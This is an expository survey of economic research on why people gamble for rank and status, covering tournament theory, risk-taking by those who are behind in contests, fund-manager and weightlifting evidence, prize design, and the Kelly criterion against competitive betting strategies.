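Between 0.25 and 2.25, each extra unit of consumption adds one unit of utility, so people are indifferent to every fair bet in that range. Outside it, extra consumption doesn't change anyone's rank, so utility depends only on the concave square root of consumption, and people refuse fair bets that could take them there. They would also insure against falling below 0.25. This resembles the behavior that Friedman and Savage wanted to explain, and Ray and Robson derive it by assuming only that people prefer higher rank, not that a step up is worth more at one end of the ranking than at the other.

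Gambling persists even when people are indifferent to it, because if they all stopped, they would be equal again and each would have a strong reason to gamble.

The steady state is inefficient. Expected utility is 5/3, or about 1.667, but it would be about 1.690 if everyone consumed 17/12 and tied for rank. Gambling therefore lowers expected utility as much as a 4% cut in everyone's consumption would. A ban would make everyone better off but would need strict enforcement, because a single person who broke it could raise their expected utility to almost 2.2. Ray and Robson prove that the steady state remains inefficient for other utility functions, including some for which a certain amount of gambling would be efficient.

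The distribution in the example has an unrealistic shape. Its density rises all the way from 0.25 to 2.25, so more people are near the top than near the bottom, and the mean of 1.42 is below the median of 1.46. In real distributions the mean is usually above the median. Ray and Robson find the same problem whenever utility is strictly concave in consumption and status together. Utility that is convex in status can avoid it, so convexity may be necessary to explain how wealth is distributed, even though it isn't needed to explain gambling.

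The result also depends on diminishing returns. If returns are constant or increasing, rich families can stay ahead. Ray and Robson describe an equilibrium for people who care only about rank and start with sufficiently spread-out wealth. In it, every family consumes the same fixed fraction of its wealth, keeps its rank forever and never gambles.

The gambles they have in mind include opening a restaurant, trying to become a professional basketball player, and joining a drug gang for low pay and a small chance of promotion. They acknowledge that people who choose such careers may do so because they overestimate their chances. A taste for rank can explain the same choices without that mistake, so the choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

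### When status is for sale

Gambling for rank is wasteful in these models because nobody compensates the people who lose rank. Becker, Murphy and Werning (2003), in *The Equilibrium Distribution of Income and the Market for Status*, study what happens if people have to buy their status. Their model has a fixed set of status positions, each with a market price. People first gamble over income and then divide their income between consumption and a position.

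Suppose the people in the last example own equal shares of all the positions and can trade them. They still gamble, because winners can buy higher positions, but everyone ends up consuming 17/12. The top position costs about 2.38 and the bottom one is free. Average utility is 1.690, the same as under a ban on gambling. Buyers must now outbid others for a high position and pay its owners, so they take account of what it is worth to other people.

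Becker and colleagues focus more on the case where status makes consumption more valuable, perhaps by giving people access to expensive clubs. Suppose utility is √(*cs*), status *s* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and average consumption is 1. If everyone consumed 1 and drew lots for status, average utility would be 0.667. With gambling and a market for status, a person with status *s* consumes 2*s*, and average utility rises to 0.707. A planner maximizing total utility would choose the same unequal distribution.

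In this model, many different starting distributions of income lead to the same final one, as long as people can reach it from their starting incomes by fair gambles. If a government equalizes starting incomes within this range, people gamble their way back to the same final inequality, though their chances of ending up with a high income become more equal. Becker and colleagues suggest that this convergence could help explain why the economist Vilfredo Pareto found similar income distributions in different countries.

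The market for rank doesn't have to be explicit. People could buy rank by owning more of something scarce and otherwise useless, and Becker and colleagues suggest that gold and diamonds come close. If people can make more of the good, they waste resources making it. If rank simply follows income, many starting points still lead to the same final distribution, but people rise in rank without compensating those they overtake, which seems closer to ordinary life.

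### Unequal wealth and unequal rewards

In these models, more equal starting wealth leads to more gambling, and the gamblers tend to be in the middle of the distribution. Hopkins argues that this overlooks a second kind of inequality, which is how much better it is to be at the top than at the bottom. Two societies with the same distribution of wealth may differ in this respect. For example, where men can have several wives, the highest-ranked men may have many and the lowest-ranked none.

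Hopkins takes the contest from *Which Inequality?*, where people give up consumption to compete for better rewards, and lets people gamble before the contest starts. In equilibrium, richer people perform better, so a person's rank in wealth determines their reward. The extra reward from an extra unit of wealth is the density of people at that wealth divided by the density of rewards at the same rank. This extra reward is large when rivals are close together in wealth, as in the earlier models, but also when the rewards are far apart.

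Suppose utility is (*cs*)^0.4, where *s* is now the reward, and wealth is spread evenly between 1 and 5. If rewards run from 0.25 to 0.75, nobody wants to gamble. If they run from 0.1 to 0.9, everyone with wealth below about 2.44, the poorest 36%, wants to. Spreading wealth over 0.5 to 5.5 instead reduces this to the poorest 9%. (Hopkins reports that nobody would gamble in this last case, but the model's own formula gives 9%.)

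The poor gamble because they expect such a low reward that a better one would be worth a lot to them. Hopkins describes them as desperate, which they may be even if they are well off in absolute terms. This fits a finding Hopkins cites from Clotfelter and colleagues (1999), that demand for lottery tickets in the United States was highest at low incomes. In the model, though, everyone may be cautious or everyone may want to gamble, depending on tastes and rewards.

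The inequality of rewards for rank also limits how equal wealth can remain. Hopkins gives an example in which utility is √(*cs*), average wealth is 0.5 and rewards are spread evenly around 0.5. If rewards run from 0.1 to 0.9, wealth in the most equal stable distribution runs from about 0.06 to 0.94. If rewards run from 0.4 to 0.6, wealth runs from 0.33 to 0.67, and as rewards become equal, wealth can too. A government that wants lasting equality of wealth may therefore do better to reduce the advantages of high rank than to redistribute wealth and leave those advantages in place.

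### Do people in unequal countries take more risks?

In *Inequality and Risk Preference*, Pickard, Dohmen and van Landeghem (2024) compared about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and made five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a prize. The study measured inequality mainly by the Gini index of income after taxes and transfers, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has all of it.

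Pickard and colleagues found that people in more unequal countries were more willing to take risks. The correlation across countries is 0.35, so inequality accounts for about 12% of the variation in average willingness. A country one standard deviation (8.5 points) higher on the inequality index has an average willingness about a tenth of an individual-level standard deviation higher. The association is similar after controlling for national income, climate, geography and democracy, and with other measures of inequality. The study found no such association for patience, trust, altruism or reciprocity, so people in unequal countries don't simply score higher on every question.

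This result doesn't necessarily contradict the models that link equality to gambling, though it seems to, because the Gini index combines inequality in starting wealth with inequality in rewards and also includes the results of past gambles. Hopkins shows that the correlation between risk-taking and overall wealth inequality can be positive if countries differ mainly in how unequal their rewards are, and negative if they differ mainly in how unequal their starting wealth is. The result therefore fits Hopkins's model but doesn't test it well, because the opposite result could have fitted too. Hopkins suggests comparing societies with different marriage customs, which change slowly and might provide an independent measure of how unequal the rewards are.

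The direction of causation is also uncertain. In all of these models, risk-takers create inequality when some of them succeed and others fail. To deal with this, Pickard and colleagues predicted each country's inequality from that of other countries in its region and found a somewhat larger effect. But neighboring countries share much of their history and culture. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, which introduced the survey data, reports that countries' preferences are correlated with religion, language structure and suitability for agriculture. Pickard and colleagues control for some of these influences, but others could make a whole region both more unequal and more willing to take risks. A second method uses a country's own inequality in the 1990s, which its people's willingness to take risks may already have affected.

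Pickard and colleagues suggest that inequality makes people take risks because they feel they have fallen behind. They found that the association between inequality and risk-taking was stronger among people dissatisfied with their income. But their estimates imply that in a country with a Gini index of 40, dissatisfied people are slightly less willing to take risks than satisfied ones. The gap closes only in very unequal countries, with an index of roughly 46 to 60 depending on the controls. Inequality may make people who feel left behind less cautious, but these estimates don't show that falling behind generally makes people bolder.

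## Tournaments and the incentive to gamble when behind

People who fall behind may take more risks even if they don't care about rank for its own sake, because many employers and competitions pay by rank. Economists call such competitions tournaments. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) used the idea to explain executive pay. A vice-president who is promoted to president may earn three times as much the next day, although their skills haven't tripled. Lazear and Rosen treat the president's salary as a prize that motivates everyone lower down. Such prizes are useful when it is easier to see which of two people did better than to measure what each produced.

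In their simplest model, two workers each choose how much effort to make, and luck then raises or lowers their output. The one with the higher output gets the larger of two fixed prizes. Each worker increases effort until

marginal cost of effort = prize gap × *g*,

where *g* measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be so close that a little more effort decides the result.

Suppose effort *e* costs *e*²/2, each unit of output is worth 1, and each worker's luck has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. A prize gap of 1.77 then leads both workers to choose an effort of 1, the efficient amount. If the standard deviation doubles and the prizes stay the same, effort falls by half, because extra effort is less likely to decide the result. The firm can restore effort to 1 by doubling the gap.

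Workers in this model can't choose how much luck matters. In an earlier draft, Lazear and Rosen (1979) left the case where they can "for some other occasion." Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, found that contestants in that case take too much risk and make too little effort. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) explains that more risk makes differences in effort matter less, so both contestants can ease off. In the example, if both workers double the standard deviation, each still has an even chance of the larger prize, but the cost of effort falls from 0.5 to 0.125. Both workers gain, and the firm loses half its output. If only one worker doubles the standard deviation, both efforts still fall to 0.63. According to Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, Hvide's contestants end up choosing infinite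 variance and no effort.

In a working paper with the same title (2000), Hvide suggests giving the prize to the person with the most moderate output. Very high and very low output would then both lose, so contestants have no reason to add risk, and high effort becomes possible again. Hvide thinks this could explain why some workplaces have norms that seem to promote mediocrity.

### Convex prizes

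With more than two contestants, the attraction of risk depends on how the prizes rise with rank. Economists call prizes convex if each step up is worth more than the step below it. Suppose five people compete for prizes of 100, 40, 15, 5 and 0. Someone who is sure to finish third gets 15. An equal chance of finishing second or fourth is worth 22.5 on average, and an equal chance of finishing first or last is worth 50. If the same total is instead split equally among the first four, each gets 40, and the person in third place has nothing to gain by gambling. An equal chance of finishing first or last is then worth only 20.

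The value of a gamble also depends on how close the rivals are, as in Hopkins's model. This is easiest to see with a single rival.

### One unit behind

Suppose two players compete for one prize, and one is a unit behind with one round to play. The difference between their results in that round is normally distributed with a mean of 0. If its standard deviation is 1, the trailing player wins about 16% of the time. If the trailing player can raise the standard deviation to 3 by taking more risk, the chance of winning rises to 37%. Bad results become more likely too, but this doesn't matter, because losing by five units is no worse than losing by one.

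The table gives the trailing player's chance of winning for several deficits.

| Units behind | Standard deviation of 1 | Standard deviation of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 37% |
| 2 | 2% | 25% |
| 4 | Almost 0 | 9% |
| 8 | Almost 0 | 0.4% |

Taking more risk doesn't help a player who is level. It helps most when a player is slightly behind, and hardly at all when a player is far behind. A player one unit behind would even accept a lower average performance in exchange for more risk. With a standard deviation of 3, the player could give up two units of average performance and still win 16% of the time.

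The leader's chance of winning falls from 84% to 63% when the trailing player takes the larger risk. The leader can respond by reducing their own risk, but copying the rival may work better because only the difference between their results matters. Suppose each player's result has a standard deviation of 2.12, which gives the difference a standard deviation of 3 if the results are independent. A leader who removes all their own risk wins 68% of the time. A leader who keeps the same amount of risk but copies the rival closely enough that their results have a correlation of 0.9 wins 85% of the time. Copying perfectly would guarantee a win. Sailors use this tactic in two-boat races, where the leading boat often turns when the trailing one does so that both get the same wind. The trailing player benefits from doing something different from the leader.

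These incentives depend on where people think they stand and what they know about their rivals. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* shows that two players who each wrongly believe they are the favorite may both choose less risk than rational players would, because each is protecting an advantage that at most one of them can have. *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2016) found in a laboratory experiment that the effect of relative pay on risk-taking depends critically on what people know about their peers' strategies and results.

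Laboratory tournaments generally support the prediction that trailing players take more risk. Eriksen and Kvaloy (2012) found that players who were behind took significantly more risk than the front-runners, and that risk-taking rose with the distance to the leader. Embrey and colleagues describe two similar results. Nieken and Sliwka (2010) gave one contestant a head start and found that the other tended to take the higher risk. In an investment experiment by Dijk and colleagues (2014), students who were behind bought assets with a small chance of a large gain, while those ahead bought assets with a small chance of a large loss.

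### When everyone can take any fair gamble

Equal players may also gamble if there are enough of them. In the ten-person contest described at the beginning, tossing a coin for 0 or 2 was better than keeping a sure 1. But if the players can take any fair gamble, the coin isn't a stable choice. Against nine rivals who toss it, a player who takes a fair gamble on 2.01 or 0 wins whenever the gamble succeeds, which is almost half the time, compared with one time in ten for a player who tosses the coin like everyone else. A player can always do better by aiming slightly above an outcome that several rivals share, so in equilibrium the players must spread their outcomes over a continuous range.

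Suppose *n* players each have a stake of 1 and can exchange it for any fair gamble that never pays less than 0. They choose their gambles freely, unlike Dekel and Scotchmer's players, who inherit their lotteries. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a given rival ends with *x* or less. A player who ends with *x* wins with probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹, which acts as the player's utility function. In equilibrium this function must be linear, for the same reason that utility is linear in Ray and Robson's steady state.

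Two points determine the line. A player who ends with 0 never wins, because all the others finish higher. A player who simply keeps the stake must win with probability 1/*n*, like everyone else. The chance of winning is therefore *x*/*n*, which reaches 1 when *x* is *n*. Setting this equal to *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ gives

*F*(*x*) = (*x*/*n*)^(1/(*n* − 1)), for *x* between 0 and *n*.

No other fair gamble gives a better chance of winning. For any outcome up to *n*, the chance of winning is the outcome divided by *n*, and any amount above *n* is wasted because *n* already wins for certain.

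| Players | Median outcome | Chance of finishing above the stake | Winner's average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 42% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 23% | 5.3 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 5% | 50 |

With ten players, the typical contestant loses 98% of the stake, and the winner ends up, on average, with more than half of the combined stakes. Nobody in the model likes risk, and no player has a higher chance of winning than if they had all kept their stakes.

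Players choose different gambles when the prizes are divided differently. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, credit the general solution to Myerson (1993). In that solution, a player's expected prize is again proportional to the outcome of their gamble. If ten players compete and all but the last share the prize equally, each has a 77% chance of finishing above their stake, but none can gain more than 11%. They choose gambles with a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss, the reverse of what players choose when the winner takes all.

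### Knowing when to stop

A player can gamble without access to every possible lottery. In the model in Seel and Strack's *Gambling in Contests* (2012), each player watches a private quantity that moves up and down at random, such as the value of an investment, and chooses when to stop it. Anyone who reaches 0 is bankrupt and has to stop, and the player who stops at the highest value wins. Casino tournaments work in much the same way, since players start with equal piles of chips and only the player with the largest pile at the end wins.

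If the quantity has no tendency to rise or fall, the final values have the distribution derived above. With two players, each can produce it by secretly drawing a number between 0 and 1 and stopping when they are up or down by that fraction of the stake. *Gambling in Contests with Regret* (Feng and Hobson, 2013) adds a penalty for players who lose but would have won if they had continued and stopped at the right moment. In equilibrium, the penalty has the same effect as adding rivals. Two players who face a penalty as large as the prize gamble as if there were three of them, so their median outcome falls from 1 to 0.75.

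Playing safe protects a lead well when the rival has a fixed set of risks to choose from, but it is dangerous in the two-player version, where the rival can design a gamble to beat a known target. Suppose the stronger player starts with 1 and the weaker with 0.5. If the stronger player simply keeps the 1, the weaker can aim just above it and win almost half the time. In equilibrium, the stronger player gambles so that every final value between 0 and 2 is equally likely. The weaker player in effect bets everything on doubling up, goes bankrupt half the time, and otherwise plays as an equal. The weaker player then wins only 25% of the time. It also matters whether the players can see each other. Seel and Strack describe a model by Anderson and Cabral (2007) in which two players watch each other continuously. Both take risks until one has a large enough lead, and the leader then switches to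 the safe option.

Contestants will keep gambling even when the odds are somewhat against them. Seel and Strack show that average losses are largest when the quantity tends to fall slightly. If it tends to fall fast, contestants expect to lose so much by continuing that they stop early, and if it hardly falls, they play for a long time but lose little. An investor whose fund managers compete for a bonus could therefore lose most when the available investments are only a little worse than holding cash.

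Embrey and colleagues tested this prediction with 240 students in Maastricht. Each student watched a number that started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second for up to 90 seconds. In the contest, students were paired, and the one who stopped at the higher number won €1.50. In a second task, the same students had no rival, and their chance of winning the prize was their final number divided by 30. Stopping immediately is the best choice here, because the number tends to fall. The table shows how far below 15 the average final number was in the last five rounds of each task.

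| Chance of a step up | Predicted loss in the contest | Actual loss in the contest | Actual loss without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 47% | 1.29 | 2.14 | 2.27 |
| 33.75% | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.64 |

As predicted, losses in the contest were largest at intermediate odds. But the students behaved almost the same way without a rival, so the contest can't be the main reason they gambled. Without that comparison, the experiment would have seemed to clearly support the theory. At the worst odds, the students lost significantly less in the contest than without it. Embrey and colleagues suggest that they had some taste for gambling itself, which the contest may have partly displaced.

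### Fund managers

Mutual funds seem like a natural place to look for gambling by those who are behind. Investors compare funds by their calendar-year returns and put much of their new money into the best performers. Managers usually earn a percentage of the money they manage, so a very good year can gain them more than a very bad one costs them. A manager who is behind in June might therefore take more risk for the rest of the year.

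Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, tested whether mutual funds that are behind take more risk, using monthly returns from 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991. They ranked the funds by their returns partway through each year and compared each fund's volatility before and after that point. Funds that were behind tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were ahead, and the difference widened over time as the industry grew and investors paid more attention to performance.

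Later work cast doubt on this result. Half a year contains only six monthly returns, so an estimate of volatility based on them has a typical error of about 30%. In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) used daily returns, which measure volatility much more precisely, and the effect disappeared. Busse traced the earlier finding to a bias in monthly estimates, which arises because a fund's returns on consecutive days are correlated. Funds also hold many of the same shares, so several hundred of them provide much less evidence than the same number of independent funds would.

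Managers' incentives may also change from year to year. A manager who is behind might take more risk in the hope of a bonus, or less for fear of being fired. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*, found that in rising markets, managers who were behind at midyear took more risk than those who were ahead, but in falling markets, when more managers lose their jobs, they took less. If both patterns are real, they could nearly cancel out in a study that combines good and bad years. The fund evidence therefore only weakly supports the simple claim that managers who are behind gamble.

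### Weightlifters

Fund returns also have the disadvantage of combining a manager's choice of risk with how well the manager carried it out. In weightlifting, the weight a competitor announces before each attempt shows how much risk they want to take, separately from how well they then perform the lift. Competitors get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their final score is the sum of their best successful attempt at each. Everyone can see the current rankings when the weights are announced.

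Suppose a lifter has an 80% chance of lifting 150 kilograms and a 50% chance of lifting 155. If the lifter needs 155 to win a medal, they should try it, even though they are much more likely to fail than at 150. Lifters who are just behind might therefore fail more often because they choose heavier weights, which someone who saw only the results could mistake for worse performance.

In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used this feature of the sport to study professional competitions. They found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind were more cautious. This matches the earlier table, where extra risk helps most when the deficit is small.

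They also found that lifters close to the top performed worse than expected, despite having more to gain. Pressure is a plausible reason. A competitor just behind the leaders may therefore have good reasons to choose a risky attempt but be less likely than usual to succeed at it. The weightlifting data are much better evidence than the fund studies, because the announced weight directly records what a lifter intended to attempt. But a failed attempt doesn't erase a lifter's earlier successes, so a failed gamble does less harm than in a sport where a single bad result can ruin a score.

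### Choosing prizes when contestants choose their risks

Some organizers want contestants to take risks. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, in which a railway offered £500 for the best locomotive and received a wide variety of designs. They ask how an organizer should divide a fixed amount of prize money to get the most effort. In their model, each contestant chooses how much effort to make and can then take any risk with their output, provided its average still equals their effort and it can't fall below 0.

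When contestants can't add risk, the division of prizes that produces the most effort depends on how the cost of effort rises. If each extra unit of effort costs more than the one before, a single prize produces the least effort, and equal prizes for everyone but the last-place contestant produce the most. If each extra unit costs less, the reverse is true. Kim and colleagues prove that when contestants can choose their risk, a single prize does at least as well as any other division, provided the cost curve switches between bending upward and bending downward at most once.

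Suppose ten contestants compete for prizes worth 1 in total, and an effort of *x* costs *x*². Their formulas give the following averages.

| | One prize | Equal prizes for all but the last |
|---|---|---|
| Effort without a choice of risk | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Effort with a choice of risk | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Best output with a choice of risk | 1.18 | 0.25 |

With rising marginal costs, as here, the single prize produces the same effort as the equal prizes, because the prizes affect how contestants gamble but not how hard they work. The single prize is far better for an organizer who needs only one excellent result, but an organizer who needs ten reliable results should prefer the equal prizes because they lead to much less variation.

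These results seem to contradict Hvide's, in which the freedom to choose risk destroys effort. The main difference is that output in Kim and colleagues' model can't be negative, so a contestant who makes no effort has nothing to gamble with. Someone who wants a fair one-in-ten chance of producing 10 has to make an effort of 1 first. Hvide's contestants can add as much noise as they like to their output at any level of effort. Kim and colleagues' assumption seems better for inventors, who usually need to do some work before they have even a small chance of success, and Hvide's for employees who can make their results harder to interpret.

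The tie between prize schemes also depends on what risk costs the contestants. Kim and colleagues point out that if taking risks is costly, a single prize becomes the worst choice when marginal costs are rising, because it leads to the most gambling. If avoiding risk is costly, as in manufacturing, a single prize becomes the best choice. When contestants can't control luck, the best scheme depends on how luck is distributed. *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) shows that a single prize is best if extreme luck is very rare. If extreme luck is common, it is better to reward several ranks, because the top few results tend to be far apart and a little more effort rarely changes who comes first.

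In *Distributional Competition*, Whitmeyer (2026) lets contestants choose any distribution of output, at a cost that depends on the whole distribution. For a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes make output higher on average but riskier. When cost depends only on average output and rises at an increasing rate, the model is essentially the same as Kim and colleagues', and prizes again affect only the risk. Average output rises with inequality when aiming for very high output adds relatively little to the cost. Whitmeyer also studies patent races and finds that firms make breakthroughs earlier than would be best for them as a group. A firm that finishes one day before its rival wins the whole patent, although society gets the invention only one day sooner.

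An organizer may also use a contest to find the most able person, as when a firm promotes its best performer. This is harder when contestants can choose how much risk to take, because a weaker candidate can gamble like the trailing player above. Kim and colleagues cite a model by Fang and Noe (2022) in which less competitive promotion rules reduce risk-taking and lead to better choices. Hvide and a coauthor (1999) found that attracting more contestants, or more able ones, doesn't necessarily produce a better winner.

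## Betting to beat a rival and betting to grow fastest

Most of the contests in the previous section end after each player has gambled once. But investors and animal lineages often carry their winnings from one round into the next, so a loss also reduces what they can stake later. Some investors may want to grow their wealth as fast as possible and others to finish ahead of a rival, and these goals seem to call for different bets.

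Suppose a gambler can bet any amount at even money, round after round, with a 60% chance of winning each time. Betting everything gives the highest average wealth, about 6.2 times the starting amount after ten rounds, but leaves a 99.4% chance of having nothing. John Kelly proposed in 1956 that a gambler should instead maximize the expected logarithm of wealth. For someone who stakes a fraction *f* of their wealth each time, the expected logarithm grows each round by

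*g*(*f*) = 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*).

The growth rate is largest when the stake, *f*, is 0.2. For any favorable even-money bet, the Kelly stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, as Thorp (2006) explains in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. With a stake of 20%, wealth typically grows by 2% per round and doubles in about 34 rounds. Above a stake of about 39%, the growth rate is negative, so the gambler eventually loses almost everything even though every bet is favorable.

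The mathematician Leo Breiman proved in 1961 that, with probability 1, a Kelly bettor's wealth eventually exceeds any given multiple of the wealth of someone who uses an essentially different strategy. Thorp explains that two strategies are essentially different if the expected gap in log wealth between them grows faster than the random variation in that gap. Any other fixed stake meets this condition. Breiman also showed that the Kelly rule comes close to minimizing the average time needed to reach a very distant wealth goal.

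By Thorp's approximation, a Kelly bettor in this game has about a 49% chance of falling to half their starting wealth at some point. Staking 10% of wealth instead lowers that chance to about 12% and keeps three-quarters of the growth rate. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists very large bets in favorable short-term situations among the Kelly rule's bad properties. For example, a Kelly bettor would stake 98% of their wealth on an even-money bet with a 99% chance of success.

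### Falling behind in the short run

Breiman's result doesn't mean that a Kelly bettor is likely to be ahead at any particular time. Suppose a rival bets on the same coin but stakes 21% instead of 20%. The rival is ahead after one round if the bet wins, which happens 60% of the time. A rival who stakes 19% is ahead after two rounds unless both bets win, so that rival leads 64% of the time. Thorp points out that after two rounds some other stake nearly always has a better than even chance of leading the Kelly bettor.

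| Rounds | Chance that a 21% stake is ahead of Kelly | Chance that a 19% stake is ahead of Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 46% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 30% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 5% | 5% |

The Kelly bettor takes so long to pull ahead because these rivals grow almost as fast. Rivals who bet further from the Kelly rule fall behind sooner. Garivaltis (2019), in *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios in Continuous Time*, gives an example with a very volatile stock, for which the Kelly rule keeps half of one's wealth in the stock and half in cash. Against a rival who puts everything in the stock, the Kelly investor has an 89% chance of being ahead after 50 periods and a 96% chance after 100.

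A rival who can change their stake from round to round is much more dangerous. Suppose the contest lasts five rounds, and the rival knows that the Kelly bettor will stake 20% each time. The rival stakes 21% in the first round. If they lose, they stake 23% in the next round, then 28%, 43% and finally everything. As soon as they win a round, they are 1% ahead and can copy the Kelly bettor until the end. They finish ahead 99% of the time and lose everything the other 1%, when all five bets lose.

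*Can You Do Better Than Kelly in the Short Run?* (Browne, 2000) compares the Kelly rule with the strategy that gives the best chance of beating another strategy by a deadline. The best stake for such a goal generally depends on the time left and the distance to the goal. *Reaching goals by a deadline* (Browne, 1999) connects these problems with digital options, which pay a fixed amount or nothing. In the five-round example, the rival similarly ends with either a fixed multiple of the Kelly bettor's wealth or nothing.

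Without a deadline, there is less reason to raise the stakes after a loss. In *Beating a moving target* (Browne, 1999), a fund manager gets a bonus for beating a benchmark by a set percentage and loses the job after falling a set percentage below it. The manager has the best chance of earning the bonus before losing the job by keeping a constant proportion of the fund in each asset. If the investments are good enough to beat the benchmark, the Kelly rule minimizes the average time it takes to do so.

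### Starting with a fair gamble

The five-round rival can win so often because it can easily aim to finish just above the Kelly bettor's wealth. *Competitive Optimality of Logarithmic Investment* (Bell and Cover, 1980) removes this weakness by letting both players gamble before they invest. Each player starts with 1 unit of money and can exchange it for any fair gamble that never pays less than 0. They then invest the result, and the player with more money at the end wins.

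In equilibrium, each player draws their starting wealth at random, with every value between 0 and 2 equally likely, and invests it by the Kelly rule, in the portfolio that would grow fastest in the long run. The draw is the same gamble that players choose in the previous section's two-player contest, which has no investments.

The proof depends on an inequality. Let *S*\* be the final value of 1 unit invested in the Kelly portfolio, and *S* the final value of 1 unit invested in any other portfolio. Then

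E(*S*/*S*\*) ≤ 1,

where E means the average over everything the market might do. To see why, suppose the average of *S*/*S*\* were 1 + *d*, with *d* positive. Move a small fraction λ of the money from the Kelly portfolio to the other one. This multiplies final wealth by

1 + λ(*S*/*S*\* − 1).

When λ is small, the logarithm of this factor is close to λ(*S*/*S*\* − 1), which averages λ*d*. The mixture would then have a higher expected logarithm than the Kelly portfolio, which is impossible because the Kelly portfolio has the highest there is. (The full proof in Bell and Cover (1988), *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios*, first cuts off extremely large values of *S*/*S*\* so that the approximation is safe.)

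Suppose one player follows the equilibrium strategy, with a starting draw *U*, while the other chooses any fair gamble *V* and any portfolio. The second player finishes ahead if *VS* is greater than *US*\*, that is, if *U* is less than *VS*/*S*\*. Because *U* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the chance that it is below any given number is at most half that number. The second player's chance of winning is therefore at most half the average of *VS*/*S*\*. That average can't exceed 1, because *V* averages at most 1 and is independent of the market. So no strategy can beat the equilibrium strategy more than half the time.

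With the 60% coin, the average of *S*/*S*\* is 1 for every stake. A bettor who stakes 21% for one round now wins exactly half the time, and so does the rival who tries for five rounds to get a 1% lead. A tiny lead rarely decides the outcome when the opponent's wealth could be anywhere between almost nothing and twice the usual amount.

Bell and Cover extend the result to any number of rounds and to any goal that depends on the ratio of the two players' final wealth, provided a higher ratio is never worse. The goal determines the starting gamble but doesn't affect the portfolio. For some goals, such as maximizing the average ratio of one's own wealth to the rival's, the players need no starting gamble. Garivaltis finds the same answer when players can trade continuously and borrow without limit. But if the rival holds even slightly less stock than the Kelly portfolio, a player can raise the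 average ratio without limit by borrowing more to buy stock, because a few enormous wins dominate the average.

Bell and Cover conclude that good short-term and long-run performance don't really conflict. This is true of the portfolio, but the starting gamble lowers expected log wealth by about 0.31, as much as the Kelly bettor gains in 15 rounds with the coin. It also gives a player a 10% chance of losing at least 80% of their wealth before investing anything. Someone who gambles only once still has the highest possible growth rate afterward. But if a fund manager competed on each round's return separately and gambled before every round, the fund would typically shrink by about a quarter per round.

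### When one player is richer

The players may also start with different amounts, as in the earlier contest where one had twice as much as the other. Bell and Cover give the equilibrium when the richer player starts with *u*, the poorer starts with 1, and both can only exchange their money for fair gambles. The richer player's final amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2*u*. The poorer player goes broke with probability 1 − 1/*u* and otherwise has the same distribution of outcomes as the richer player. The poorer player therefore wins with probability 1/(2*u*). If the richer player starts with ten times as much, the poorer one goes broke 90% of the time and wins 5% of the time.

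An outcome of *x* for the poorer player, for any *x* up to 2*u*, beats the richer player's gamble with probability *x*/(2*u*). The poorer player's outcomes average 1 under any fair gamble, so no fair gamble can win with probability greater than 1/(2*u*).

These chances also show that trying to take a small lead before a final gamble doesn't help. Suppose two players with equal wealth bet on the 60% coin for one round, see the result, and then make their fair gambles. A player who stakes 21% against 20% ends the round slightly richer 60% of the time and slightly poorer 40% of the time, but the deficit is larger than the lead, so their overall chance of winning is just under 50%. Bell and Cover prove that no portfolio chosen to set up the final gamble can do better than the Kelly portfolio. A player who falls behind, or gets ahead because the rival made a mistake, can still use that knowledge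 when choosing the gamble.

### Competing for a larger share

Selection usually depends on shares rather than on who is ahead. In *The growth of relative wealth and the Kelly criterion* (Lo, Orr and Zhang, 2017), one of two investors chooses a fixed stake to maximize their expected share of the pair's combined wealth. This is the share-based competition described earlier, except that both investors bet on the same events.

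Lo and colleagues prove that the Kelly rule is the best reply to a rival who follows it. If the rival doesn't, the best reply depends on who is richer. The table gives the best stake for one round with the 60% coin, calculated from their formula.

| Investor's initial share of the wealth | Rival stakes 10% | Rival stakes 20% | Rival stakes 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
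| 80% | 16% | 20% | 24% |

If a rival deviates from the Kelly rule, a richer investor should deviate in the same direction, though never as far, and a poorer one should deviate in the opposite direction. An investor's share of the pair's combined wealth follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the ratio of their wealth to the rival's. The curve bends downward when the investor is richer, so they benefit from reducing the difference between the two portfolios, and upward when they are poorer, so being different helps. A leading sailor has a similar reason to copy a rival, but the investors here get no prize for coming first.

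The benefit of departing from the Kelly rule is small. Against a rival who stakes 30%, an investor who starts with 20% of the wealth can expect to have 20.14% after one round by following the Kelly rule and 20.21% by staking 5%.

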